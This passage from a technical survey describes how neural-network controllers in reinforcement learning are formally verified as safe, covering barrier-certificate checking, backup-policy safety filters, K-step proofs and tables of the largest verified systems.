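The condition multiplies the gradient of a network by the dynamics, which makes it hard for an SMT solver to check. The team's software puts linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics over small triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. It then combines these into one linear lower bound for the whole condition. A linear function on a triangle is lowest at a corner, so the software only checks the corners. If the bounds neither prove nor refute the condition, the software splits the triangle at its longest edge and tries again.

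The software took 1.66 and 5.83 seconds on two benchmarks, while the SMT solver dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds on the same networks and timed out on two other benchmarks. The software verified the largest network, which had layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, in 145 seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

Splitting the state space into regions is therefore still a main obstacle, although network size no longer is. The benchmarks have only a few state variables, yet the number of regions ranged from 1,432 to 3,026,098. The largest case took 36 minutes, even though its certificate had just two layers of 64 neurons. The proof shows only that a safe action exists, not that a trained policy will choose it, so the policy still needs a separate check or a filter that corrects its actions.

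### Sets that nobody has to write down

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid describing the invariant. They start with a small base set in which a simple controller can keep the system forever. A second policy, the backup, learns to return the system to the base set from further away. The invariant consists of all the states from which the backup succeeds within a fixed time without breaking a safety limit. The software checks whether a state belongs to the invariant by simulating the backup from that state.

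Suppose the cart has no disturbance, a controller can hold it within |x| ≤ 0.5, and the backup can move it towards the middle by up to 0.5 per step. With three steps allowed, the backup can bring the cart into that range from anywhere in |x| ≤ 2. At x = 1.8, the policy proposes to move 0.1 to the right. The backup could then take the cart from 1.9 to 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4, so the software permits the move. If the policy instead proposes to move 0.4 to the right, the cart would land at 2.2 and could not return in time, so the software replaces the action with the nearest acceptable one, a move of 0.2.

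The actual method turns this test into linear constraints on the action. Nobody has to verify the backup network, because any state from which it fails is left out of the set. A poor backup makes the set smaller but not unsafe. The set can also have a complicated boundary. For a simple vehicle with three state variables, the learned backup with a long time limit recovered 98 per cent of the largest possible invariant set on the cross-section examined.

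The hardest test is a quadrotor with ten state variables that has to fly a vertical loop under a 3-metre ceiling. The ideal loop reaches 3.5 metres, so following it exactly would break the limit. The quadrotor stayed under the ceiling in all 10,000 simulated flights. Its average position error was 0.59 metres with the learned backup and 1.34 metres with a hand-designed one. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Most of the extra computation goes into correcting the action, and the amount needed for that step depends on the number of controls and constraints. The number of state variables affects a different part, which simulates the backup and calculates how a small change in the starting state would alter the run. The computation for that part grows with the cube of the number of state variables, which is much slower than exponential growth.

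The guarantee covers the policy only when it runs with the filter. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter after training, every flight exceeded the ceiling. The theorem also assumes a known model without random disturbances, an initial state inside the set, and a fast enough control rate. The cart's disturbance would invalidate the guarantee, since the simulated backup run might differ from the real one. Yun and colleagues leave safety limits that depend on camera images or other perception to future work.

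### Guarantees for a limited number of steps

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) consider invariance extremely hard to use beyond the simplest dynamics. They settle for a proof covering the first K steps. In one of their examples, a drone needs 50 steps to fly through a group of obstacles.

One method trains the policy to be easy to verify over a gradually increasing number of steps. During training, it keeps a list of states that violate the safety limits or come close, and returns to them as the number of steps grows. If one policy cannot handle every starting state, the method keeps it for the states where it works and trains another for the rest. It also reuses bounds from earlier checks, because each training update changes the network only slightly. On five driving and drone problems, it verified safety over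 up to ten times as many steps as earlier methods. The environment model is itself a ReLU network, so the proof holds for the real system only if that network describes it accurately enough.

A guarantee limited to K steps suits tasks that end, such as landing or passing an obstacle. For a controller that runs indefinitely, the proof extends to unlimited time if every run is back inside the starting set after K steps, because the argument can then start again. On the cart, this condition fails for the starting set |x| ≤ 0.5, since a constant push to the right keeps the cart outside it forever. The condition holds for |x| ≤ 1.2, which is already an inductive invariant.

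### The largest verified cases

The proofs in this table include the trained policy network itself:

| Case | State variables | Policy network | What the proof shows | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (Zhou and Tripakis) | 2 | two layers of 1,024 neurons | stays in the safe region forever | the invariant |
| Cart-pole (Bacci and colleagues) | 4 | two layers of 64 | pole stays within 12 degrees forever | the template's directions |
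| Docking by k-induction (Mandal and colleagues) | 4 | two layers of 20 | distance or speed falls within 12 steps | both quantities and a redesigned policy |
| Docking by certificate (same group) | 4 | up to five policies, each with two layers of 20 | docks without entering an unsafe state | regions, network sizes and margins |
| Pensieve (Amir and colleagues) | 25 | 384 neurons | never picks the top resolution in certain slow conditions | the property and input limits |
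| Aurora (Amir and colleagues) | 30 | one layer of 48 | output stays above a bound in excellent conditions | the property and relevant inputs |

The last two rows have by far the most variables, but they concern single decisions, so they require no search for an inductive set and errors do not build up.

Larger systems appear when the proof covers something other than a policy that already exists:

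| Case | State variables | What the proof covers | Property | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled oscillators (*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*) | 13,659 | the dynamics with a controller trained for the proof | every angle stays below a limit | the knowledge that the system is monotone |
| Motorway (same paper) | 1,000 | the dynamics alone | density stays below a limit | the same |
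| Oscillator with filter (Zhu and colleagues) | 18 | a simple program used as a shield | stays within fixed limits | the program's form and the polynomial's degree |
| Hovering drone (Tsai and colleagues) | 14 | 81 feedback laws | tracking error stays within limits | the library of laws |
| Quadrotor loop (Yun and colleagues) | 10 | the backup policy and filter | stays below the ceiling | the physical model and base controller |
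| Barrier function benchmarks (Vertovec and colleagues) | 2 to 4 | the dynamics and a certificate with up to 512 neurons | some allowed input keeps the state inside | the equations and a trained candidate |
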